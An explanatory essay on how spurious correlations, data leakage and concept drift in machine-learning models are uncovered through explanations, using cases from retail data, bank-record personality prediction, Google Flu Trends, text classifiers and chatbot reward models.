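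The explanation for a trend can make sense and still suggest that the trend won't last. Visitors who reached Gazelle from a coupon site, MyCoupons, tended to look at a brand named American Essentials. Kohavi and colleagues explained that the brand sold mostly socks, which often cost less than the $10 that a coupon took off the price. If this is why, the link will probably disappear when the coupons expire. *Lessons and Challenges from Mining Retail E-Commerce Data* (2004) describes a similar case, in which visitors with low-resolution screens rarely used a shop's search function because the search button lay beyond the right-hand edge of the screen. A model could have used screen resolution to predict who would search, but it would have stopped working once the shop moved the button into view.

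### Predicting personality from bank records

Ramon and Martens, who had worked on the metafeature rules, also tried rule extraction on spending data. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of 6,408 Americans who had linked their bank accounts to a non-profit's money-management app and filled in a 30-statement personality questionnaire. They made 4.5 million transactions in 2019, each with a date, an amount and one of 285 categories, such as "Taxi" or "Discount Stores".

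The researchers turned these records into 578 inputs per person. Of these, 570 give the share of the person's transactions and the share of their spending that went to each category. The other eight describe their spending overall, such as the average transaction size. Because the categories group many merchants, the data are much less sparse than Facebook likes, so the researchers built their rules directly from the inputs, without metafeatures.

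The labels came from the questionnaire, which measures the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Anyone above the 66th percentile on a trait counted as "high". The researchers trained random forests to predict high and low scores on each trait, and on narrower facets such as anxiety. Their AUC ranged from about 53% to 64% and averaged 59%, compared with 58% for linear models. Guessing would score 50%, so the signal is weak, and a few accidental or temporary patterns could make up a good part of it.

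Ramon and colleagues then extracted rules from each "high" model, with at most three questions per rule. One rule classifies people as highly conscientious if more than 0.4% of their transactions go through Square Cash, an app for sending money to friends and family, and more than 0.3% are for beauty products. Another classifies people as highly open to experience if more than 0.1% of their money goes through Venmo, a similar app.

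These thresholds are very low. A user with the median 621 transactions in the year satisfies the rule for conscientiousness by making three Square Cash payments and two beauty purchases. A user with the median total of $33,650 satisfies the Venmo rule by sending about $34 in a year. It is harder to believe that the rules describe a personality when they are stated as counts and dollar amounts.

To explain the rules, the researchers suggest that shopping at discount stores fits the self-control of conscientious people, and they cite earlier work in which conscientious people cared more about clothes and appearance. Both ideas are plausible, but people can think of a reason for almost any rule once they have seen it. Frequent shopping at discount stores also appears in a rule for high agreeableness, which self-control explains less well. The check would have been stronger if psychologists had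 written down beforehand which links they expected and which they would reject.

### The people the rules leave out

The rules also describe only part of what the models do. The table gives the figures for each trait. The researchers compare their rules with random labels, which match the models 56% to 61% of the time. A harder comparison is to label nobody "high", and the fourth column shows how often that would match. (It follows from the share of people whom each model labels high.)

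| Trait | Labelled high by the model | Fidelity of the rules | Fidelity of labelling nobody high | Recall of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 29.8% | 79.0% | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| Conscientiousness | 29.1% | 75.8% | 70.9% | 45.8% |
| Extraversion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 45.4% |
| Agreeableness | 26.6% | 81.6% | 73.4% | 59.8% |
| Openness | 31.6% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 45.7% |

The rules for openness agree with the model only 3.7 percentage points more often than a baseline that labels nobody as high in openness. The gain is largest for extraversion, at 11.8 points.

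Recall matters most to someone looking for flaws. Out of 1,000 people, the conscientiousness model labels about 291 high. The rules recover 133 of them and miss 158, and they also label about 84 people high whom the model does not. If the model labelled some of those 158 high for a bad reason, such as purchases at a type of shop that exists in only one region, an auditor could read all three conscientiousness rules, find them sensible, and never discover the problem.

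Even people covered by the same rule may have got their label for different reasons. The researchers also produced local explanations, which are small sets of spending habits that would flip a person's label if moved to the median value. For people labelled neurotic, these sets contained about two habits on average, and 91.1% were unique. Two women satisfied the same rule for neuroticism, which requires little use of Square Cash, small transactions and little spending on clothes. The local explanation for one consisted of petrol stations, Square Cash and taxis. The explanation for the other consisted of transaction size, clothes, fast food and public transport, so the rule alone would not show that taxis or fast food contributed to the women's labels.

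### When the users of an app change

Square Cash appears in 13 of the 14 rules, and the remaining one uses Venmo. The count slightly exaggerates Square Cash's role, because it is the first question in the trees for four of the traits, and a tree's first question appears in every rule that follows from it. Still, an app for paying friends is an odd thing to find at the top of four personality models. Ramon and colleagues do not offer a reason and treat it as a hypothesis for future research.

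They do argue that the link may not last. An app may start out with a small group of similar users and then spread to everybody else, so that using it no longer says much about a person. Researchers call it "concept drift" when the relationship between an input and an outcome changes from what it was in the training data. For example, suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people use an app, and that 60% of the users are highly conscientious but only 25% of the others are. A rule that labels the app's users highly conscientious is right for 120 of the 200. If 600 more people join, and 25% of them are highly conscientious, the app has 800 users, of whom 270 are highly conscientious. The rule is then right only 34% of the time, even though nobody's personality has changed.

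This worry about Square Cash is sensible, but the researchers did not test it. They trained and tested their models on different people from the same year, so both groups were using the app at the same stage of its spread. A proper test would need spending records and questionnaires from a later year. The records end in December 2019, shortly before the pandemic changed what people bought and how they paid, so a comparison with 2020 or 2021 would have been informative.

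*Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Behavioral Data* (2021), the published version of the study, suggests that metafeatures, which group related features, could make explanations more stable. A single coffee shop or website may close, but people will probably keep buying coffee. A metafeature for all payment apps would still apply after Square Cash declined, but it would also combine Square Cash with Venmo, which the models use differently.

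It is equally uncertain whether the rules hold in another population. The published version lists its sample of low-income American households as a limitation and adds that explanations can help to detect patterns peculiar to a sample. Explanations can suggest candidates, but a second sample is needed to confirm which are peculiar to the first. It is also hard to tell how unusual these users were. The study puts their average spending at about $15,000 a year, but its table gives a mean of $47,236 per customer. Dividing that mean by three, the average household size in the data, gives $15,745. This is exactly the figure the study quotes for spending per head in poor American households generally, so one of the numbers may be misplaced.

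### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of a model built on behavioural data was Google Flu Trends. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, well before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, could publish its own figures. Its developers looked through about 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC, and ended up using 45.

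As with the Facebook pages, there were so many candidate search terms that some were bound to match by chance, and seasonal patterns made spurious matches more likely. Flu rises in winter, and so does interest in other winter events, so the 1,152 data points contain far fewer than 1,152 independent observations. Searches for high-school basketball, a winter sport in America, followed the flu figures closely. The developers noticed such terms and removed them by hand.

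Reading the model worked to some extent. A list of inputs is about the simplest global explanation, and people who knew that basketball does not cause flu could use it to correct the model. But they could only remove the search terms that sounded wrong. If basketball had matched because of the season, medical-sounding terms could have matched for the same reason, and nobody would have thought to remove them. The system was partly detecting winter, and it completely missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season.

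After Google's engineers updated the model that year, it developed a different problem. Its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. A simple projection from the CDC's older reports and the time of year had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the CDC data with Google's estimates cut Google's error by about half, so the searches contained some real information.

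The most likely cause is that Google changed its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looked up flu in general might now also look up treatments, without being any more ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. A media scare may have contributed in the last of those winters, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

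This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 terms and outsiders could not check which had changed. But if the explanation is right, a reader of the list would have had little chance of spotting the problem. A doctor would approve of searches for flu treatments as an input, because their link to flu has a clear reason and would have looked likely to last. To see that it might not, the reader would have needed to know what Google's search team was planning.

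Checking the output would have worked much better. If the estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next. Anyone who regularly compared the estimates with the CDC's later reports could have seen this pattern and corrected much of the error without knowing its cause.

### Inputs from after the outcome

Some patterns predict the outcome well in the collected data because the outcome has already affected the inputs. This is a form of leakage, which *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) defines as predictive information about the outcome that enters the data while people collect, combine or prepare it. The paper's simplest example is a model that predicts illness from the number of workdays a person has missed.

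They also describe a case from their own work at IBM, where analysts wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM's products. The analysts correctly began by using what they knew about each company up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, to predict purchases over the following year. Later they added text from the companies' websites, which seemed to help a lot. But they could only get the current websites, not the websites as they had been at the end of 2006. Companies that had bought Websphere, an IBM software product, often mentioned it on their sites. A model would use the word to predict that a company was about to buy Websphere, when the company had probably added it after buying.

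As with the asthma rule, a held-out test would not reveal this leak, because the test companies' websites also date from after their purchases. Real prospects have no reason yet to mention the product. The analysts removed the obvious words by hand and warned that subtler leaks could remain. For instance, a site might advertise a job that only makes sense at a company running that kind of software.

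Models of heavy spenders are especially prone to leakage. According to *Lessons and Challenges from Mining Retail E-Commerce Data*, the amount of tax a customer pays predicts heavy spending very well, because tax rises with the bill. Free shipping may also predict it, if the shop offers free shipping on orders above $50. Most readers would immediately recognise the tax rule as spurious, but the shipping rule is more plausible because free shipping might also persuade people to spend more. A manager who believed that could waste money by offering it to everybody.

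The same example appears in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), a blogger's notes on a lecture by Claudia Perlich, one of the IBM researchers. In another of Perlich's examples, the task was to predict which customers of an online shop would buy jewellery, and a very successful model picked the people whose recorded spending was zero. The organisers had deleted all jewellery purchases to hide the answer, but the data included only people who had bought something, so anyone left with no purchases must have bought only jewellery. A readable rule exposes this sort of flaw well, because "customers who spend nothing buy jewellery" is absurd enough to lead a reader to the mistake in the data.

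Other leaks are harder to recognise. In a 2008 competition, contestants had to work out from hospital records which patients had pneumonia. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia diagnosis, so a record with no diagnoses left almost certainly belonged to a pneumonia patient. Rosset and colleagues won with an AUC of 0.88, and estimated that the leak alone would give an AUC of 0.84. Their model had an input that described the leak explicitly, but when they removed it, the AUC was still 0.88. They concluded that other inputs, which a program had built automatically from several tables, had probably captured the leak too. Somebody reading a summary of that second model might find no input that looked suspicious.

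The model's score could have revealed the spurious trend. In one experiment, the team changed only how the number of diagnoses was represented, from a quantity to a set of categories, and the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88. They recommend exploring the data before modelling, trying the model early in conditions close to its real use, and investigating any model that does much better than expected.

The surest way to prevent leakage is to separate inputs and outcomes by time. For each customer, you choose a moment *t*, use only what the records contained at *t*, and predict something that happens afterwards. *Lessons and Challenges* recommends that retailers take customers who made small purchases in the first year and use that year's behaviour to predict who will spend heavily in the second, rather than describe heavy spenders. This is difficult because a shop may overwrite an old address or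 correct a category months later, which is why Perlich advised keeping a date on every entry.

Separating inputs from outcomes by time would not have prevented the failures of Google Flu Trends or the Gazelle email rule. It guarantees that an input came before the outcome, but the link between them may still be temporary.

### How much case reports can prove

Case reports like these show that people sometimes find spurious trends by reading what a model has learned, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this works. An analyst who reads the rules and finds nothing odd has little to publish, whether the model was sound or the flaw was well hidden, so ten published successes could come from twenty attempts or from two thousand. False alarms are even less likely to be published, because someone who deletes "Curly Fries" from a model because it looks silly may never learn whether it was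 a genuine predictor.

The cases also differ in how well they have been confirmed. The cause is known for the email answers and the jewellery buyers because somebody knew how the form or the data had changed. For Websphere, the analysts inferred the order of events from what was on the websites. The flu model certainly made errors, but their cause is uncertain, and the Square Cash case is only a suspicion. According to the published version of the spending study, future research still has to establish how effective such explanations are for auditing.

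The discovery did not always come from explaining a model, either. In the 2009 account, the IBM analysts found the Websphere problem by examining the websites. In mathbabe's notes on the lecture three years later, the winning model showed that the word was a good predictor. The difference may be an accident of note-taking, but the flaw came to light through a model only in the later version. In the email example, a correlation and a plot against time were enough. Perlich was wary of reading too much into decision trees because they are so unstable, and spoke of an "illusion of understanding".

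KDD-Cup 2000 is more informative than most case reports, because many people worked on the same data and the organisers described the failures too. The 31 participants spent about 200 hours each on average. More than half submitted at least one answer that used decision trees, so readable models were common. Even so, Kohavi and colleagues complain that many participants who thought they had found something interesting never looked for its cause. Several claimed that every buyer who came from the site ShopNow was a heavy spender, which was true, but there were only six such buyers. Very few realised that one of the brands whose popularity they were predicting had only been on sale since 26 February. The organisers had supplied a calendar of the shop's marketing events, and the participants who ignored it did badly.

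## How do spurious trends in text classifiers come to light?

Text is easier to check than shop records in one respect, because anyone who knows the language can read it. But a text classifier, which labels documents as, for example, "positive" or "negative", may handle many thousands of them, and a local explanation highlights the important words in only one. If "not" gets a high attribution score in one sentence, the reader still doesn't know whether the model treats it the same way everywhere.

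### Adding up scores for single words

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) combined thousands of local explanations into a global one. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to label film reviews from IMDB. They then gave each word in a review an attribution score, which measures how strongly a small change in that word affects BERT's output. They kept the five highest scores per review and set the rest to zero. This turned each review into a row with one column for every word in the vocabulary, like a row of Facebook likes, and a standard clustering method grouped the rows that shared high-scoring words.

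They first tried this on sentences in which they had planted pairs of made-up words that decided the label. One of the three resulting clusters contained all 227 sentences with planted words and no others.

They then clustered 2,500 real reviews that BERT had labelled negative. Four of the five clusters had top words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". The fifth, with 5% of the reviews, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained ratings such as "4/10", so BERT could classify them from the rating alone. At least 12% of IMDB reviews contain such a rating. Ratings do indicate what the reviewer thought, but a model that relies on them will do worse on text without them.

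Counting words would have missed this pattern, because the number 3 appears in both positive and negative reviews and hardly correlates with the label on its own. Clustering did not find every case either. In the fifth cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, but the cluster included only half of the 245 reviews with one. In most of the other half, at most one digit was among the five top-scoring words, so BERT may have relied on different words there. The result also depends on the scoring method. Clusters based on Integrated Gradients, another popular method, identified the ratings poorly.

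A model trained to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia had learned a spurious trend. One cluster of non-toxic comments consisted of automatically generated lines beginning "redirect talk:", which made up more than 1% of the test set. The model classifies these correctly without detecting toxicity. Its overall accuracy of 93% was also unimpressive, since labelling every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time.

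A high attribution score suggests that a model uses a word, but changing the text is a more direct test. Ebert and colleagues took the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments and inserted each into 10,000 non-toxic ones. The model's probability of "toxic" rose by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 31 points for the ten words that correlated most strongly with the toxic label. Masking the words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points for the first set and 22 for the second. The attribution scores were therefore a better guide to what the model uses than the correlations. These results don't show that the model is wrong to use those words, because inserting an insult into a polite comment may really make it toxic.

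The same rows can help explain a single odd mistake. The model labelled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" toxic. The most similar training comments contained swear words that people had broken up with spaces or punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate piece. The researchers found a plausible reason for 22 of 28 puzzling mistakes this way. They found one for 20 when they used correlations instead of attribution scores, and they concede that the difference may not be meaningful.

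### Features of the whole text

These rows record only which words scored highly, so they cannot reveal patterns in word order, position or length. In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (2023), Robeer, Bex and colleagues used 24 features of the whole text, such as its number of sentences, its reading difficulty, whether it has emojis, and how many of its words express joy. They calculated these for 5,027 Reddit comments that a language model had labelled positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous.

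An algorithm then ran many tests of statistical independence and drew a graph of the links that remained. For example, suppose comments with emojis get the label "positive" more often, but the difference disappears among comments with equally joyful words. The algorithm then removes the direct link between emojis and the label. It can sometimes also infer that something unmeasured affects both.

The label "positive" was directly linked to joyful words and to how positive the words were on average, as one would hope. Emojis were linked to it only through an unmeasured factor. The label "neutral" was directly linked to the number of sentences, which looks like a shortcut, since having more or fewer sentences does not make a comment neutral.

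The graphs were very stable when Robeer and colleagues rebuilt them from random subsamples, but stability is weak evidence that the features matter much to the model. To check this, they trained a second model to predict the first one's labels from the features. With the six features for length and style, it had an F1 score (calculated in the same way as f-fidelity) of 32% for "neutral". Labelling every comment neutral would have scored 47%, because the original model labelled 1,546 of the comments neutral. The comparison is a little unfair because the second model was not trained to maximise this score, but the six features evidently leave most of the neutral labels unexplained. The graph is also based only on observation. Robeer and colleagues left testing whether changing a feature changes the output to future work.

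### From a correlation to a test

A pattern can correlate with the label in the data without the model using it. Counting is enough to establish the correlation, but to find out whether the model uses the pattern, someone has to remove it and see whether the output changes.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate both steps. Their main data set is MNLI, which contains pairs of sentences called a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Earlier researchers had found that models often predict "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation, and "entailment" when the two sentences share many words.

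They took 5,000 pairs, with equal numbers of each label, and showed them without the labels to the language model GPT-4o in batches of 40. They asked it for superficial patterns that the task does not require, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. For instance, a line might return true if the hypothesis contains "no", "never" or another word from a list. Running the code shows exactly which pairs contain a pattern. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 were left after they removed duplicates and faulty code.

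The strength of a correlation is measured by the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

For a pattern that suggests "contradiction", *a* and *b* are the numbers of contradictions with and without the pattern, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other pairs. Based on the published percentages, the 1,500 pairs set aside for checking included 500 contradictions, about 158 of which had a negation in the hypothesis, compared with 140 of the other 1,000 pairs. The odds ratio, (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*), is then (158/342) / (140/860), or about 2.8.

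Fisher's exact test gives the probability, or p-value, of counts at least this uneven if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level by luck. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which

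$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

Here *m* is 516 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. This keeps the expected share of flukes among the accepted patterns at about 5%. Patterns that passed on 70% of the data had to pass again on the remaining 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava then merged patterns that usually occur together and kept the ten that ranked highest on a combination of strength and frequency.

### Editing the pattern out

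They then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019, use these ten patterns. GPT-4o made counterfactual edits, which remove a pattern with as few changes as possible and keep the correct label. In one example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas and that "all" the stone towers are Hindu. The hypothesis is that neither kind may be a pagoda because "no one knows" the style. The edit deletes "all" and changes the hypothesis so that temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The edited sentences still contradict each other but no longer contain the words on the lists.

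The code confirms that the pattern has disappeared, and a different language model works out the label without seeing the original one. The effect of an edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the original pair, *x′* the edited one, and *y* the label that the pattern suggests. A pattern counted as exploited if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a significance test at the 1% level ruled out chance. The table shows the results, with the average change for BERT.

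| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | Exploited by BERT | Exploited by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
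| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "there" or similar, then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| Absolute words in both, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
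| "All" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six. The strength of a pattern's correlation was a poor predictor of whether the models exploited it. Sharing more than two words had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect, and neither model was found to exploit the pattern with the highest odds ratio.

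The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern, although the conclusion is right in general. The odds ratio of 10 seems to be based on six of the 1,500 pairs, five of them contradictions. The test included only 27 edited pairs and, according to the appendix, had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two of the patterns that counted as exploited. It would be more accurate to say that the test did not settle whether the model uses this pattern. The pattern may also not be entirely spurious, because "all the shops are open" and "no shops are open" do contradict each other.

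The verdicts for RoBERTa on the three patterns above it are better supported, since the average effects were below 3 points. They also help to answer the objection that some edits changed the meaning of the sentences. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and judged that five no longer clearly had the original label, because an entailment or a contradiction had moved slightly towards neutral. (On a more lenient reading, all 50 passed.) A model that classifies by meaning should give the original label a lower probability after such an edit. If one edit in ten lowered the probability by 70 points for this reason, the average would fall by 7 points, which is about the effect found for the negation patterns. But the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's predictions for these three patterns, so changes in meaning probably don't explain the effect on BERT's. The comparison can't rule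 out that explanation for the six patterns that both models exploited.

### A null result that is easy to misread

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where they expected it to find no shortcuts. It selected ten patterns on IMDB and ten on SST-2, a data set of single sentences from reviews. All were lists of opinion words such as "stupid" or "superb". Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 occurred often enough to test. BERT exploited none of these, and removing them changed its probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava reason that opinion words are not a shortcut because they are what the task measures.

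But BERT can't be ignoring opinion words, because "terrible" and "worst" had some of the highest scores in the clusters that Ebert and colleagues made from the same reviews. An IMDB review has about 231 words, and an edit that removes "terrible" has to leave the review negative, so BERT can usually rely on something else in it. The edits only test whether a model needs a pattern when the other evidence is still there. An auditor who reads "not exploited" as "not used" could dismiss a pattern that decides the label in shorter texts.

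The ten patterns for IMDB also leave out ratings such as "4/10". A program could easily search for these, so either GPT-4o did not propose such a pattern or the filters ranked it too low.

### Does repairing the flaws help?

Removing the influence of a harmful pattern should improve a model on cases where the pattern leads to the wrong answer. HANS is a test set of such cases. For example, "the lawyer near the judge smiled" contains every word of "the judge smiled", but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%, because it labelled almost everything "entailment".

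The best repair trained BERT together with a small helper model that saw only whether each pattern was present. Because the helper already accounts for the patterns, BERT gains less from learning them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6% on HANS. The repaired BERT still got most cases wrong in two of the three categories where the hypothesis does not follow. Picking single words by their correlation with the labels, a simpler approach, also achieved much of the improvement. With a slightly weaker repair method, these words raised BERT to about 60.5% and the patterns from UNMASK raised it to 63.8%, though Ravuru and Srivastava ran the simpler approach only once.

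They also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Human annotators had also marked which of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female, each comment mentions. This gives 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. UNMASK was not given the identity labels, but six of its ten patterns contained identity words, which together covered all eight identities except "male" and "female".

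Here the best fix was to retrain only the last layer of each model on data in which every combination of pattern and label is equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used the human identity marks had reached 70.1%. BERT's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%.

The result depended heavily on the repair method, however. With the helper-model method, patterns from UNMASK gave a lower worst-group accuracy than single words did (66.0% against 69.3%). The model stopped treating identity words as a sign of toxicity, so it became more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight identities but missed more of the toxic comments about each of them.

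The pattern with the largest effect on CivilComments was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these insults, along with any other patterns in the same comment, lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. If opinion words count as legitimate evidence in a film review, it is hard to see why insults should count as spurious evidence of toxicity. UNMASK measures only whether a model depends on a pattern, so it cannot show whether that dependence is justified.

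Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot find shortcuts that are hard to write as code, such as a topic or a style. They also note that an edit may change more than the pattern, and that because the edits remove patterns that occur together, each measured effect is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. A full run on MNLI costs under $10. When an openly available model replaced GPT-4o, eight of the ten selected patterns were similar, according to a language model that compared the lists.

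### Choices between chatbot answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score *r*, usually by assuming that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores, so a spurious trend in the choices can end up in its behaviour.

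Two answers usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them does not show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, but a model might equally attribute the choice to Brown coming first in the alphabet.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first half of UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer good answers to bad ones. In the part about staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be the rejected ones (odds ratio 6.4), as were answers with more than three bullet points. In the part about safety, answers with an apology had 25 times the odds of being the better one. When the user asked for personal information, an answer that contained a refusal phrase was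 always the better one. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 23. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

Odds ratios can make these patterns seem stronger than they are. About 82% of the long answers were rejected, but so were about 75% of all answers, since guessing on this benchmark is right 25% of the time. Some of the patterns are also intended, because a chatbot should refuse to reveal personal information. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model here, so their results apply to the benchmark and don't show what any model has learned.

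### Naming what people prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such patterns in seven datasets of choices between two answers. They embedded each answer, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, so that its features describe how the two answers differ. They used 32 features for each dataset, with about four active per pair. A language model named the features, and the researchers kept only names that could predict where the feature was active in new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the answer's length constant.

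In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers, they found that refusing was often the right response to a toxic request, and that users had chosen the unsafe answer. In HH-RLHF, an older collection from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two collections therefore trains on contradictory preferences.

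The clearest spurious trend came from a dataset called Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggested that these answers lost because they were off topic, as the users had not asked about sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, because 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject itself, and so mark down a good answer to someone who had asked about it.

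There is some evidence that the features match people's real reasons. Some participants had explained their choices in writing, and a language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier method, in which a language model summarises the choices as written principles. Movva and colleagues report that this method found fewer significant preferences and missed the preference against refusals.

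The named features also miss much of what predicts people's choices. Predictions based on them had an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a black-box reward model, so the features capture about two thirds of that model's improvement over guessing. The problem was more severe for Wojtowicz and colleagues, who had a language model propose 15 dimensions on which chatbot answers differ. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between the answers' embeddings. The best possible 15 directions would have captured roughly 40%, but they would have had no names.

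Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features only correlate with people's choices, and add that a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. They then trained a reward model on the LMArena choices. It picked the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After they flipped the choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that changing those pairs changes the model. The gain probably overstates the harm the pairs had done, though, since flipping them also adds 1,000 examples in which the refusal wins. The new score is also still low, as the other reward models listed for the same benchmark in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*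 (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) score between 82% and 98% on safety.

### Looking inside the reward model

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that is easier to inspect. It converts a language model's internal numbers into sparse features and scores each answer with a weighted sum of them, as in a linear model of Facebook likes. A feature that GPT-4o named after harmful advice has a negative weight, and one named after ethical considerations has a positive weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and the scores of other answers hardly changed. Their largest model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above all the conventional reward models they compared it with.

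The weights are the last step of the calculation in this design, so they show directly whether the model uses a feature. However, the feature's name may not describe it accurately. One of the three passages printed as examples of "ethical considerations" is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature often responds to such lines, the model is partly rewarding a polite formula, and a reader who saw only the name and the positive weight would approve of the feature.

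The main features that separate true from false answers in the reward model of *SparseRM* (2025) include "untrue remarks" and "negation or disagreement". The questions come from TruthfulQA and are about popular misconceptions, so the true answer often denies something. The model may therefore be using negation as a shortcut for recognising true answers, much as models used it to predict contradiction in MNLI. Editing the negations out would be a way to check.

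Sparse features can also reveal when a reward model has been disturbed. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers paraphrased answers that a reward model had originally ranked correctly. A classifier using the model's raw activations distinguished the paraphrased inputs from normal ones only 51% of the time, while one using the sparse features did so 95% of the time. A developer could use this as a warning that a score is unreliable. To learn why, they would still have to find out which features had changed and whether those features were named correctly.

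## What can a global explanation show about overfitting?

The gap between training and test accuracy reveals whether a model overfits, so you don't seem to need an explanation for that. But the gap doesn't show which inputs cause the overfitting. If an explanation could, the developer could remove those inputs or group them with others, much as Google's engineers deleted searches for high-school basketball from their flu model.

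### Shuffling one input at a time

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on one input. You measure the model's loss (the number or size of its errors), shuffle that input's values among the cases, and measure the loss again:

$$I_j = L(f, X_{(j)}, y) - L(f, X, y)$$

Here *f* is the model, *X* the data, *y* the true labels, and $X_{(j)}$ the same data with column *j* shuffled. The result depends partly on the random shuffle, so analysts repeat the shuffle. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of group behaviour in games where players can contribute to a shared pot, uses 30 shuffles per input on data the models had not seen.

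Suppose an online shop wants to predict which customers will send back their next order. It has 1,000 training customers and 1,000 test customers, and somebody has accidentally included the customer number as an input. The shop assigns these numbers at random, but a large decision tree can use them to identify each training customer.

| | Training customers | Test customers |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the model | 2% | 30% |
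| Error after shuffling the customer number | 30% | 30% |
| Importance of the customer number | 28 points | 0 points |
| Error after shuffling the number of earlier returns | 20% | 45% |
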